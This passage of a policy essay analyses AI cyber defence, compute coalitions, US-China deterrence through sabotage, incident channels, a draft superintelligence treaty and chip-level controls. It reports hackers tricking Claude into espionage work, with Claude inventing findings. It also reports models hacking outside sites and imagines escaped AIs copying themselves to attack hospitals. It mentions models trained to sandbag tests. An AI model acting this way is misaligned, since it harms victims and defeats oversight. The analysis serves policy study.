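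The magazine's other main argument is that Amodei is wrong to divide countries by whether they are autocracies. Autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, and the magazine thinks other countries should care about whether it attacks its neighbours. On that measure, Current Affairs considers the United States much more dangerous than China, citing American invasions and support for coups. It would rather both countries worked on AI through international institutions, including the United Nations.

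Amodei has an answer to the charge that repression is an internal matter. He wrote that a government with far better AI than anyone else could dominate other countries, and he doubted that nuclear weapons would reliably deter it. He also admits that democracies may abuse AI, though he writes much more about abuse at home than about wars abroad. Readers can reject the magazine's comparison of the two countries and still accept that being a democracy doesn't make a state peaceful.

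Belfield responds more directly to the fear of war. He argues that a rival has good reason to fear a surprise attack from one government acting in secret, but less reason to fear one from a project shared by many governments and companies, because someone would have to persuade all the partners to join the attack without word getting out. The partners could also show the rival some of their safety assessments. These are advantages over a purely American project, but they don't fully answer the example of 1914, when the danger also came from promises that pulled allies into one another's quarrels. Amodei's June proposal includes mutual defence, but he doesn't define what kind of AI attack would trigger it. Another problem is how a rival might retaliate.

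The coalition also differs from the Triple Entente of 1914 in its offer of membership. The Entente had no standing terms on which Germany could join, whereas Amodei wants everyone to join eventually. This could make the coalition less threatening to a hesitant middle power, meaning an influential state other than the United States or China, but it would probably do little to reassure Beijing. In January Amodei also discussed a stronger view, that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who read both essays might conclude that China could join only under a different government.

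### Risks that cross the coalition's borders

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) accepts much of Amodei's case for regulation at home but thinks Amodei draws the wrong conclusion about what to do abroad. Ryan points out that an AI-designed disease or a runaway AI would harm people whatever their government's alliances. Inspectors must therefore be able to look wherever the risk is, including in countries the coalition distrusts. Ryan also makes a separate point about legitimacy, that countries expected to obey the rules should have some part in writing them.

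Ryan's main precedent is the nuclear powers, which had alliances but also helped create the NPT and the IAEA for rivals as well as friends. He proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on how to verify AI agreements, and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks help set the standards. A body with a broader membership than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He notes that Amodei's plan treats developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although weak hospitals and poorly protected networks leave many of them especially exposed.

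Zelikow and colleagues had already made the best case against starting with every country. They consider the record of universal controls on biological and chemical weapons discouraging. Even the United States and the Soviet Union, which had only each other to satisfy, took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement, and only after the worst confrontation had passed. Governments that haven't yet worked out their relations with their own AI companies are in a poor position to negotiate a worldwide agreement. A small coalition can begin at once and pass on what it learns.

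Ryan accepts that verification is hard. He cites the talks on biological weapons inspections, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, and concludes that governments should start early because the work takes so long. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, as Belfield points out. A broad institution can start with weak powers and gain stronger ones, but AI may advance too quickly for such a slow start.

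Ryan's objection is very strong if the coalition is trying to enforce a rule such as "nobody may secretly train a model that designs pathogens", since one country outside the rule could defeat it. The objection is weaker if the coalition is trying to repair software, because a good patch works on any machine where someone installs it, and nobody has to inspect a foreign data centre first.

Amodei would reply to countries outside the coalition that they can share in the benefits by joining. The offer is substantial, because it includes chips, better medicines and protection against AI attacks. But he wants staying outside to become "less and less attractive", which requires the coalition to withhold something from non-members. It can withhold chips and good trade terms. Withholding security patches and warnings would be a poor choice, because a criminal who takes over an unprotected hospital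 network in a non-member country can use it to attack members. The coalition could make chips conditional on membership and still give patches to everyone. Amodei doesn't separate the two in his June essay, and unless the coalition does, its method of recruiting members will weaken its own defence.

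## What happens when the attacker is a rival bloc?

A compute majority protects much better against an escaped AI or a criminal gang than against a rival state. China, for example, has data centres that nobody outside the country can switch off, intelligence services, and the means to retaliate. American companies would still own several times more compute than a Chinese-led bloc, but that advantage would not lead to victory as easily.

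### What a state can do that an escaped AI can't

If an escaped AI rents chips from a cloud company, the company can close the account, and if it hides on somebody's servers, the owner can wipe them. The coalition can do neither to a Chinese state data centre. It could refuse to sell China new chips, but the chips China already has would keep running, and bombing the data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. So when the attacker is a rival bloc, Premise 1, that attackers hold little compute, is true only if the rival owned few chips before the conflict began.

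States can also prepare for years without anyone noticing. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that states have large teams of hackers and deniable networks from which to launch attacks. In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel and Mott (2025) are especially concerned about pre-positioning, in which hackers break into a power grid or telephone network and stay there so they can disrupt it in a later crisis. A coalition that waits for an attack before moving chips from other work to defence may find that the attacker has been inside its networks for years.

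According to Lohn, cybercriminals often live in countries that protect them from their foreign victims, and the host government sometimes directs them. Some are state hackers earning money on the side. So the coalition can't assume that a criminal gang has only its own resources, because a government could lend it chips and deny it.

The biggest difference is that a rival bloc can retaliate. Karnofsky's comparison with the police fails here because an arrested burglar can't cut off the city's electricity. If the coalition disabled the servers of a Chinese intelligence service, China could attack a member's power grid or stop selling it rare earths. Members that depended on Chinese supplies might then refuse to help, and the share of compute available to the coalition would shrink when it was needed.

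Governments have to take part in a defence against a state. Google can repair Android and remove an intruder from its own servers, but it can't impose sanctions or threaten force. Hurel and Mott argue that deterring serious cyberattacks takes all of a government's tools, including economic and military ones. A coalition against rogue AI could consist largely of companies, but a coalition against China would look much more like a military alliance. Its members would have to agree about China before they could agree on much else.

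### The same majority against two attackers

A small calculation shows how much the opponent matters. Suppose the five hyperscalers hold 71 of the world's 100 units of compute and the coalition uses 5% of their share, or 3.55 units, for defence. In one case, an escaped AI attacks with all of the 0.1 unit it has obtained. In the other, a rival state attacks with 10% of its 10 units, or 1 unit. Only the 71 is an estimate from data. The other figures are illustrative, although 10 units is within the range of estimates for China.

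| | Escaped AI | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Compute it holds | 0.1 unit | 10 units |
| Compute it uses to attack | 0.1 unit | 1 unit |
| Coalition's odds if attack and defence need equal compute | 35.5 to 1 | 3.55 to 1 |
| Coalition's odds if attack needs a quarter as much | About 9 to 1 | About 0.9 to 1 |

In the last row, each unit of attacking compute is as effective as four defending units. The coalition is still far ahead of the escaped AI, but it falls slightly behind the rival, despite owning seven times as many chips.

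The coalition could match the rival by raising its defensive share from 5% to just over 5.6%. But to get the same 9 to 1 odds it has against the escaped AI, it would have to use 35.5 units, or half of all its compute. If the rival raised its own share from 10% to 20%, it would give up one more unit of ordinary work, and the coalition would have to give up four more to keep pace.

AISI's finding that success rises with each doubling of compute supports the same conclusion. Even if attack and defence need equal compute, the coalition's compute lead is about five doublings over the escaped AI but fewer than two over the rival.

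### What the odds leave out

Better models can make up for fewer chips, and at present this favours the coalition. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. It also cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. If both figures are right, the best Chinese models have less than a third of the cyber capability of the best American ones. This comparison is very rough, and the advantage lasts only as long as the rival can't use the American models.

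Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude that year to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split each attack into tasks that looked harmless separately. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its results. Since Anthropic rents most of its chips from American cloud companies, the attackers were in effect renting the coalition's own compute. This helped the defenders in one way, because Anthropic could see the activity and ban the accounts, which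 it did over about ten days, but could not have done if the group had used a Chinese model running in a Chinese data centre.

The odds are also calculated as if there were a single battle, but an attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose the coalition spread its 3.55 units evenly over 100 networks. A rival that aimed its one unit at a single network would have 28 times as much compute there as the defenders. This example exaggerates the problem, because many networks run the same software, and when someone finds and fixes a flaw in Windows, every network that installs the patch benefits. But it fairly describes the danger to a factory or water company with unusual equipment that nobody else is checking.

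Such places are often easy targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, contrast the Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates, with power and water systems that may go years or decades without a patch. Some can't stop running long enough to install one, and some use software whose maker has gone out of business. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends this worry to whole countries, since a poor state with old systems will face stronger attackers but may be unable to use AI defences. In a simple model from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected number of open flaws rises substantially when AI makes attackers four times faster while defenders work at their old pace.

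The main equation used by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compares preparation times and does not include compute. They were modelling a contest between AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the reasoning also applies to rival blocs. An attack succeeds if the time needed to prepare it is shorter than the defender's lag plus the time needed to prepare a defence. Suppose a rival needs 10 days to turn a newly found flaw into an attack. The coalition finds the flaw 5 days after the rival does, takes 4 days to write a patch and then waits 26 days for hospitals to install it. The attack comes on day 10, but the defence isn't ready until day 35. More chips might cut the time to write the patch to one day, but the defence would still be ready more than three weeks after the attack.

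### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Nobody has measured how much compute an attacker needs compared with a defender, so the assumption of a quarter could be much too high or much too low. In land war, the usual rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Lohn found no consensus on whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though many people believe they do, and cites estimates of the cost of an offensive operation that differ by a factor of a million.

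Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders and 48 more general claims about cyber conflict, then asked how AI might change each one. For example, attackers can choose when and whom to strike, while defenders design their own networks and can watch everything that happens on them. Lohn concluded that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, with no single answer for the whole field. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives one reason why. One model may be slightly better at finding flaws and another at writing patches, and the result depends on how those abilities interact, which a single compute ratio can't show.

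The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to help attackers first, in the next few years, because they can automate most of what they do and need only one way in. Defenders still have to check alerts, coordinate with colleagues and make sure that patches don't break anything. Later, continuous AI monitoring and better-designed software could give defenders the advantage, if governments and companies invest enough. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects the same order. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had on balance helped defenders so far, but it was writing about systems that mainly automated single tasks.

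Project Glasswing provides better evidence than any of these forecasts. Mosk (2026) compared the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude (*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure before the launch, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms afterward.

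Mosk found that attackers exploited about as many flaws as before, so the lower percentage doesn't mean there were fewer attacks. But the extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers either, which had been a serious worry. The fall was mainly in flaws that attackers were already using when the company disclosed them. Mosk thinks Mythos was finding flaws before attackers did.

This is encouraging about ordinary attackers but much less informative about states. The data come from public records of flaws that attackers were caught using, so they leave out any flaw that an intelligence service is saving for a future war or using unnoticed. Mosk also couldn't observe whether customers installed the patches, which is the step power and water companies find hardest.

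### Why a defensive build-up can look like preparation for attack

AI cyber defence is especially likely to set off the security dilemma, in which one country's defences alarm another, because defending and attacking software both start with finding its flaws. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which an AI tries to break into a system. The results can help the owner fix the flaws or an intruder exploit them. A neighbour can see whether a country is building walls or tanks, but defensive and offensive testing differ only in what people do with the flaws they find.

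Chinese officials may doubt that Glasswing is defensive. American companies are using a model that finds flaws better than anything available in China, and Chinese servers run much of the same open-source software. In early November, more than 4,000 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unpatched. A Chinese official could conclude that an American company holds a list of possible ways into Chinese networks. Many of these flaws would probably be useless for an attack, but the official cannot check which ones.

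Chinese companies have reacted much as the security dilemma predicts. OODAloop's *China's Mythos Moment* reports a warning that China would face "one-way transparency" if American organisations could find the weaknesses in its networks and it had no equivalent tool. The Chinese security company 360 has since announced two systems, one to find flaws automatically and one to defend networks and respond to attacks. They are named after a sword and a sabre in a famous martial-arts story, according to The Wire's *Global AI Arms Race Escalates as China Unveils Its Own Rival*. 360 describes both systems as defensive, and Anthropic describes Mythos the same way, but neither government has much reason to believe the other's company.

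Rivals also can't easily reassure one another by counting what each side has. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is much harder to count and that tests of its abilities are often badly wrong. Two governments may therefore look at the same data centres and disagree about who is ahead, and if each assumes the worst, both may conclude that they are behind.

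American policy adds to these suspicions. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on March 6, a month before Glasswing began, promises to use both offensive and defensive operations and to defeat adversaries before they get into American networks. It doesn't limit American responses to cyberspace, and it calls for AI agents to expand both "network defense and disruption". In his introduction, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026), Trump boasts of capabilities that other countries "can only begin to imagine".

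The White House means this partly for criminals who rob hospitals and pensioners, and it also plans much ordinary protection, such as securing water systems and replacing old government computers. But it also wants to give private companies incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) suggests that companies might then take on malicious hackers directly and independently. It also raises the question of who would vet these companies and approve their targets. The firms best able to do this work probably include several that already use Mythos for defence, so a foreign government would have even more trouble telling a defender from an attacker.

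According to some reports, Mythos itself may also serve both purposes. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* repeats a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt the model, and that unnamed sources said the agency could use it against networks in countries including China and Iran. This second-hand, anonymous account is weak evidence about what the NSA does, but a Chinese planner would probably still take it seriously.

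Rival states already hack each other all the time, which is one reason not to expect disaster. Hurel and Mott describe a school of thought called persistent engagement, which treats this constant contact as normal and tries to wear opponents down without starting a war. They also note that no cyberattack has yet amounted to a use of force. Finding more flaws might therefore lead only to more spying. But the security dilemma can do harm without a war. Fear of the other side's stockpile gives each government another reason to keep flaws secret, which leaves its own companies and hospitals exposed.

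### The proposal to deter by sabotage

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt and Wang accept that rivals will feel threatened, and they try to make use of that reaction. If one state alone builds and controls superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, it may be able to dominate all the others. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. Rivals lose either way, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage the project before it is finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

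A state could begin by spying on a rival, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are hard to prevent, because hypersonic missiles can reach any data centre above ground and building a data centre underground takes three to five times as long. They therefore believe MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, and that a state which understands this won't try to get superintelligence alone.

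They don't expect the standoff to stay stable without help. They want governments to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, to put large data centres far from cities and to allow inspections. They also want rivals to agree not to fortify their AI projects. The precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, because a country that could shoot down the other's missiles might be tempted to strike first.

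Critics doubt that the threat would stop anyone. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, points out that deterrence assumes outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress in time. David Abecassis argued that AI systems might go from doing all AI research themselves to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections put this transition at months to years. Even so, a rival's spies would have to notice that it had begun and convince their leaders.

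Another difficulty is deciding when an attack would be justified. A developer could add chips and automate research so gradually that no single step seemed to justify one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact threshold. They say American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid to test this. This is a reasonable point about extreme attacks, but hackers who hide in infrastructure and wait are already testing how far they can go below that level, so an unclear threshold may still encourage a lot of dangerous behaviour.

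Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND think the punishment is too weak. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if a rival goes ahead, because the rival must spend money on protection and may choose less risky methods. Their reply treats sabotage as a way to slow a race, which is more modest than the original claim that deterrence would persuade states not to start one.

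Both sides of the debate recognise the danger of war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a race to superintelligence would create this danger anyway and that clear rules for sabotage would reduce it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing also raises the risk of escalation, but points out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. As with nuclear weapons, there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it or doesn't understand it. The paper adds that states might compete by building AI that strongly favours its own side and polices its rivals, which could encourage AI to seek power.

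In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these personal judgements gives about a 25% chance that the whole sequence happens as MAIM's supporters expect. The chance that China carries out serious sabotage, whether or not the United States then backs down, is 42%, which is more relevant to a coalition that has to protect its data centres.

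### Would a compute majority invite sabotage?

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to act against bids for dominance, above all projects in which AI does AI research without people. They would spare data centres that only run consumer services, and they don't want states to punish anyone just for owning most of the world's chips. By that standard, a coalition that used its compute to patch software would have little reason to fear such action.

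But China would have to believe that the compute was for defence. In the earlier example, the coalition used 3.55 units for defence. With the world's stock at the end of 2025, that is about 710,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as in Colossus 1. The same chips could run AI researchers as easily as AI security guards, and outsiders would have almost no way to see the change. The defensive work would look like everyday business if many companies did it in their ordinary data centres, but if Washington gathered the chips into one secret reserve, it would look much more like the government superintelligence project that Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to attack.

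The coalition's stated aims would also affect how China read its intentions. Amodei's 2024 plan for military superiority over autocracies is close to the kind of project MAIM is supposed to stop. A coalition formed only to repair software would give China much less reason for sabotage, even if it owned the same chips. If China attacked anyway, it would damage more than the project it feared, because cutting a data centre's power stops the security agents running there as well as any training.

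The two strategies conflict most directly over how well to protect data centres. The compute-majority argument requires them to be as secure as possible, because an attacker who takes over chips can use them against their owners. MAIM requires that they remain vulnerable to rival states. Delaney concludes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not seek the highest level of cyber security for AI projects. If China can see into a project and disrupt it by hacking, it has less reason to use missiles.

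Hendrycks and colleagues do want strong protection against terrorists and criminals, so their ideal data centre would keep out a gang but not the Chinese intelligence services. This might be possible while states are much better at hacking than anyone else. But the same paper warns that AI could give small groups skills that only states have had. Criminals could then exploit any weakness left open for Beijing, and perhaps an escaped AI could use it to get chips. Inspections could give China another way to check what the coalition was doing without leaving data centres vulnerable, but Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on them.

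## Could the United States and China defend together against rogue AI?

An AI that nobody controls would threaten both the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, though neither has yet promised to report anything in particular. If the channel works, China's computing power could help stop an escaped AI even while Chinese hackers are attacking American companies. A defence that included both countries would not be a geopolitical bloc, because the two main rivals would both belong to it.

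### Why rivals might help each other

The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, argues that cooperation requires self-interest, not trust. The Chinese Communist Party has gone to great lengths to remove threats to its rule, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country would be another such threat. The think tank suspects that Beijing worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors than about Chinese developers, which Beijing thinks it has under control. That worry has some basis, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that models they were using internally had hacked other organisations' sites, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models.

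In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) also expects the party's obsession with control to matter, even though Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats from AI as American fearmongering. In September, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 added loss of control to its list of risks. The developer DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Thorbecke doubts that these recent changes will be enough.

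The two governments want somewhat different things from talks. In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's agenda reportedly focused on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a problem of misuse. Chinese state television, in a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for talks, demanded a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". It also demanded that Washington show that its rules bind American companies, for example through outside audits. An escaped AI that attacks both countries should qualify as a genuine security threat more easily than almost anything else on the agenda. The Center for American Progress still warns that American complaints about copied models and Chinese complaints about chip controls could take up the talks entirely.

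### One escaped AI in two countries

Suppose an AI agent goes rogue inside an American company and copies itself to outside computers. Some copies run on rented machines in Ohio. Others break into a freight company's servers in Shenzhen and use them to attack Chinese banks and American hospitals. The developer notices and tells the US government.

If a rogue AI were running on cloud accounts in Ohio and machines in Shenzhen, neither the American nor the Chinese government could shut it down alone. American officials could get the cloud company to close the accounts, but only the Chinese authorities could lawfully seize the machines. They would need to act at about the same time, because an AI that survived in one country could spread back to the other.

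| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Must tell the other | That a model has escaped, how to recognise its copies, which Chinese addresses it uses and how it breaks in | Which machines it took over, where it went next and whether any copy is still running |
| Would rather hide | How American agencies can see what happens on Chinese servers, and any flaw their own hackers use | Which state networks were easy to enter, and any Chinese hacking tools on the same machines |
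| Might be tempted to | Hold back a flaw that still works against China | Keep a copy of the American model |

If an American AI broke into Chinese banks and American hospitals, and an American official called to say that nobody had ordered it to, Chinese officials would first have to decide whether to believe the official. The same software would behave in much the same way if the NSA had sent it. Showing that the AI had worked with little human help would prove little, since Claude did most of the tactical work in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 and a state was still behind it. The US government could offer the developer's logs and point to the attacks on American hospitals. But a government can forge logs, and a ruthless one might accept some damage at home as cover.

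Immediate help would be the most convincing evidence, because an attacker is unlikely to tell its victim how to find and delete the attacking software during the operation. China could also use this information without settling who was to blame. Chinese leaders would return to the question of blame when they decided whether to retaliate, and by then the AI might have done a lot of damage.

A full warning also reveals weaknesses. If the AI enters through a software flaw, telling China about the flaw gives Chinese intelligence a way into every American hospital that has not yet installed the patch. The two sides could reduce this risk by first exchanging the AI's file signatures and network addresses, which help defenders find it without revealing how it got in. That would be enough to remove the AI from the servers in Shenzhen, but not to stop it from breaking in again.

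Washington might find it hardest to give up the model itself. The freight company's servers would hold a working copy of an advanced American model that its developer refuses to sell in China. Beijing could promise to delete every copy, but Washington would have no way to check. American officials might fear this so much that they would delay the call and secretly try to wipe the servers. If Chinese defenders caught American intelligence inside a Chinese network while the country's banks were under attack, nobody would believe that a rogue AI was responsible.

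Either country might also be tempted to stand by while a rogue AI harms the other. Suppose China has cleared the AI from its own servers and knows of copies in America that the Americans haven't found. A week's silence would do 100 units of damage to the United States, and Chinese leaders count a rival's loss as a gain one tenth the size of an equal loss to themselves. They would then gain 10 units from silence. If silence gives the AI a 20% chance of coming back and doing 100 units of damage in China, their expected loss is 20 units, so they should warn the Americans. If better defences cut that chance to 5%, the expected loss falls to 5 units and they are better off staying silent.

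The numbers are invented, and they leave out trade and the risk of getting caught, both of which favour giving a warning. But the example shows that the two countries share an interest because the AI can cross borders, and that this interest weakens as either country becomes more confident in its own defences. The same calculation applies to an American government that has removed the AI from Ohio and is watching it damage Chinese networks.

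Finally, a joint defence would require each government to take the other's calls in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined. An AI that can copy itself in minutes would leave much less time to arrange such talks.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two governments made their clearest commitments during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, when they published nearly identical texts. They established a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The Chinese version is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

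*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side, and they differ in small ways. The American text uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promises another exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text still uses "AI" and promises the exchange "in" November. More seriously, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In the Shenzhen example, a government could stay silent without breaking any published promise.

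The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could help if an AI attack looked like the start of a war, but they had not yet concluded it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

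The earlier agreement, from Trump's visit to Beijing in May, was only to hold talks. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said on May 19 that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the dialogue when Geopolitechs published *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. The agreement was still progress, because the previous official dialogue on AI had been in May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

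Accounts of what happened in Shenzhen on November 19 rely mostly on what officials said afterwards. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. Bessent described an understanding about military AI, but reports of it vary. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that humans would always take part in military decisions that use AI. Thorbecke quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which would still allow autonomy in minor ones. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

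The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI and nothing about military decisions or guardrails. In it, Xi tells Trump that the two countries "should" coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. This is Xi's proposal, and the only new agreement in the account is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described two leaders with rather different aims on the day of the meeting.

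So the published common ground is a dialogue and a channel. The channel's usefulness depends partly on who is at each end of it. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action. Bessent's Treasury led the American preparations, but as a finance ministry it would need someone else to examine the AI in an emergency. The Center for American Progress had sensibly suggested that the two sides begin with a narrow definition of a genuine threat and expand it later. It also wanted American officials to brief the Chinese on the Hugging Face incident and answer their questions, which would have tested how much each side was willing to reveal before an emergency.

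### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Some researchers want the United States and China to prevent the most dangerous AI from being built at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a full draft treaty. The two powers would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing Executive Council. Other countries would join for security and access to permitted AI, or under pressure from sanctions.

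The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times the limit to train. People could keep using existing models.

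To verify this, governments would find the world's AI chips through sales records, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones.

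The limit of 16 chips makes cheating slow. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. A hidden group of 16, each running at half that speed, would do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second and need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. But a cheater could connect several hidden groups, and better algorithms keep making models more capable for the same number of operations. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to check than chips because inspectors can't count what researchers are thinking about and would have to rely on interviews and informers.

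A more immediate weakness is that the treaty does little about existing models. An escaped model could run without any new training. Chip tracking would still help, because the authorities would know where all the large data centres were and could search them. Small groups of chips outside the monitored facilities would be much harder to search, and an AI that needs only a few dozen chips might keep running there.

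Inspections also reveal secrets, a drawback that Scher and colleagues accept. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same difficulty in 1963, when their disagreement over a complete ban on nuclear tests centred on how many inspections to allow each year (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never agreed on a number, and instead banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each could detect from outside. There is no such easy compromise for AI, since a satellite may show that a data centre is using a lot of power but not what it is computing.

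Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Bessent gave much the same reason in September for refusing to pause at all, saying that the Chinese wouldn't. That reason supports a joint agreement as much as it counts against a pause, but neither government has offered such an agreement.

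### Chips with built-in rules

The chips could also do much of the inspecting. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. The second processor could certify, for example, that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone opened the case, the chip would erase the secret key it uses to sign such statements, so nobody could forge them, and it could also destroy itself.

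The second processor can enforce rules as well as check them. The owner might set the rules, or a group of states might have to agree on any change. Chips could, for example, stop working unless they were updated every three months. The designs would be public, so Chinese engineers could inspect the controls on American chips and vice versa.

This would help with the escaped AI in Shenzhen more directly than a limit on training. A chip could encrypt a model before exporting it, so that only approved chips could run it. The copies on the freight company's servers would then be useless to the AI and to anyone in Beijing who wanted to keep one. But the AI could still misbehave on its developer's approved chips and attack other networks from there, as the models in July's incidents may have done.

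Requiring both governments' consent would prevent Washington from switching off Chinese data centres through an update, so China would have less reason to fear the system. But either government could also block a new rule needed in an emergency. They could write some emergency rules in advance, though these would only cover situations they had foreseen. An attacker who stole a signing key might also be able to use a false update to disable or take over many chips at once.

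The same technology could prevent a repeat of the American cutoff in June. A developer could put its model on chips in another country with a guarantee of permanent, private access. Neither the developer nor its government could then take the model back, and the other country could not copy it or remove its safeguards. But because access would be private, the developer could no longer spot and ban misusers the way Anthropic did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

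Nobody makes these chips yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure. A case that can resist a determined state is very hard to build. Tests of a model's capabilities are also unreliable if its developer has trained it to fail them on purpose.

Older chips would lack the controls. Because the world's stock of compute more than doubles each year, chips made with the controls would make up most of it after one year of production. But an escaped AI would still have plenty of older chips to run on.

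### The record of the 2015 cyber agreement

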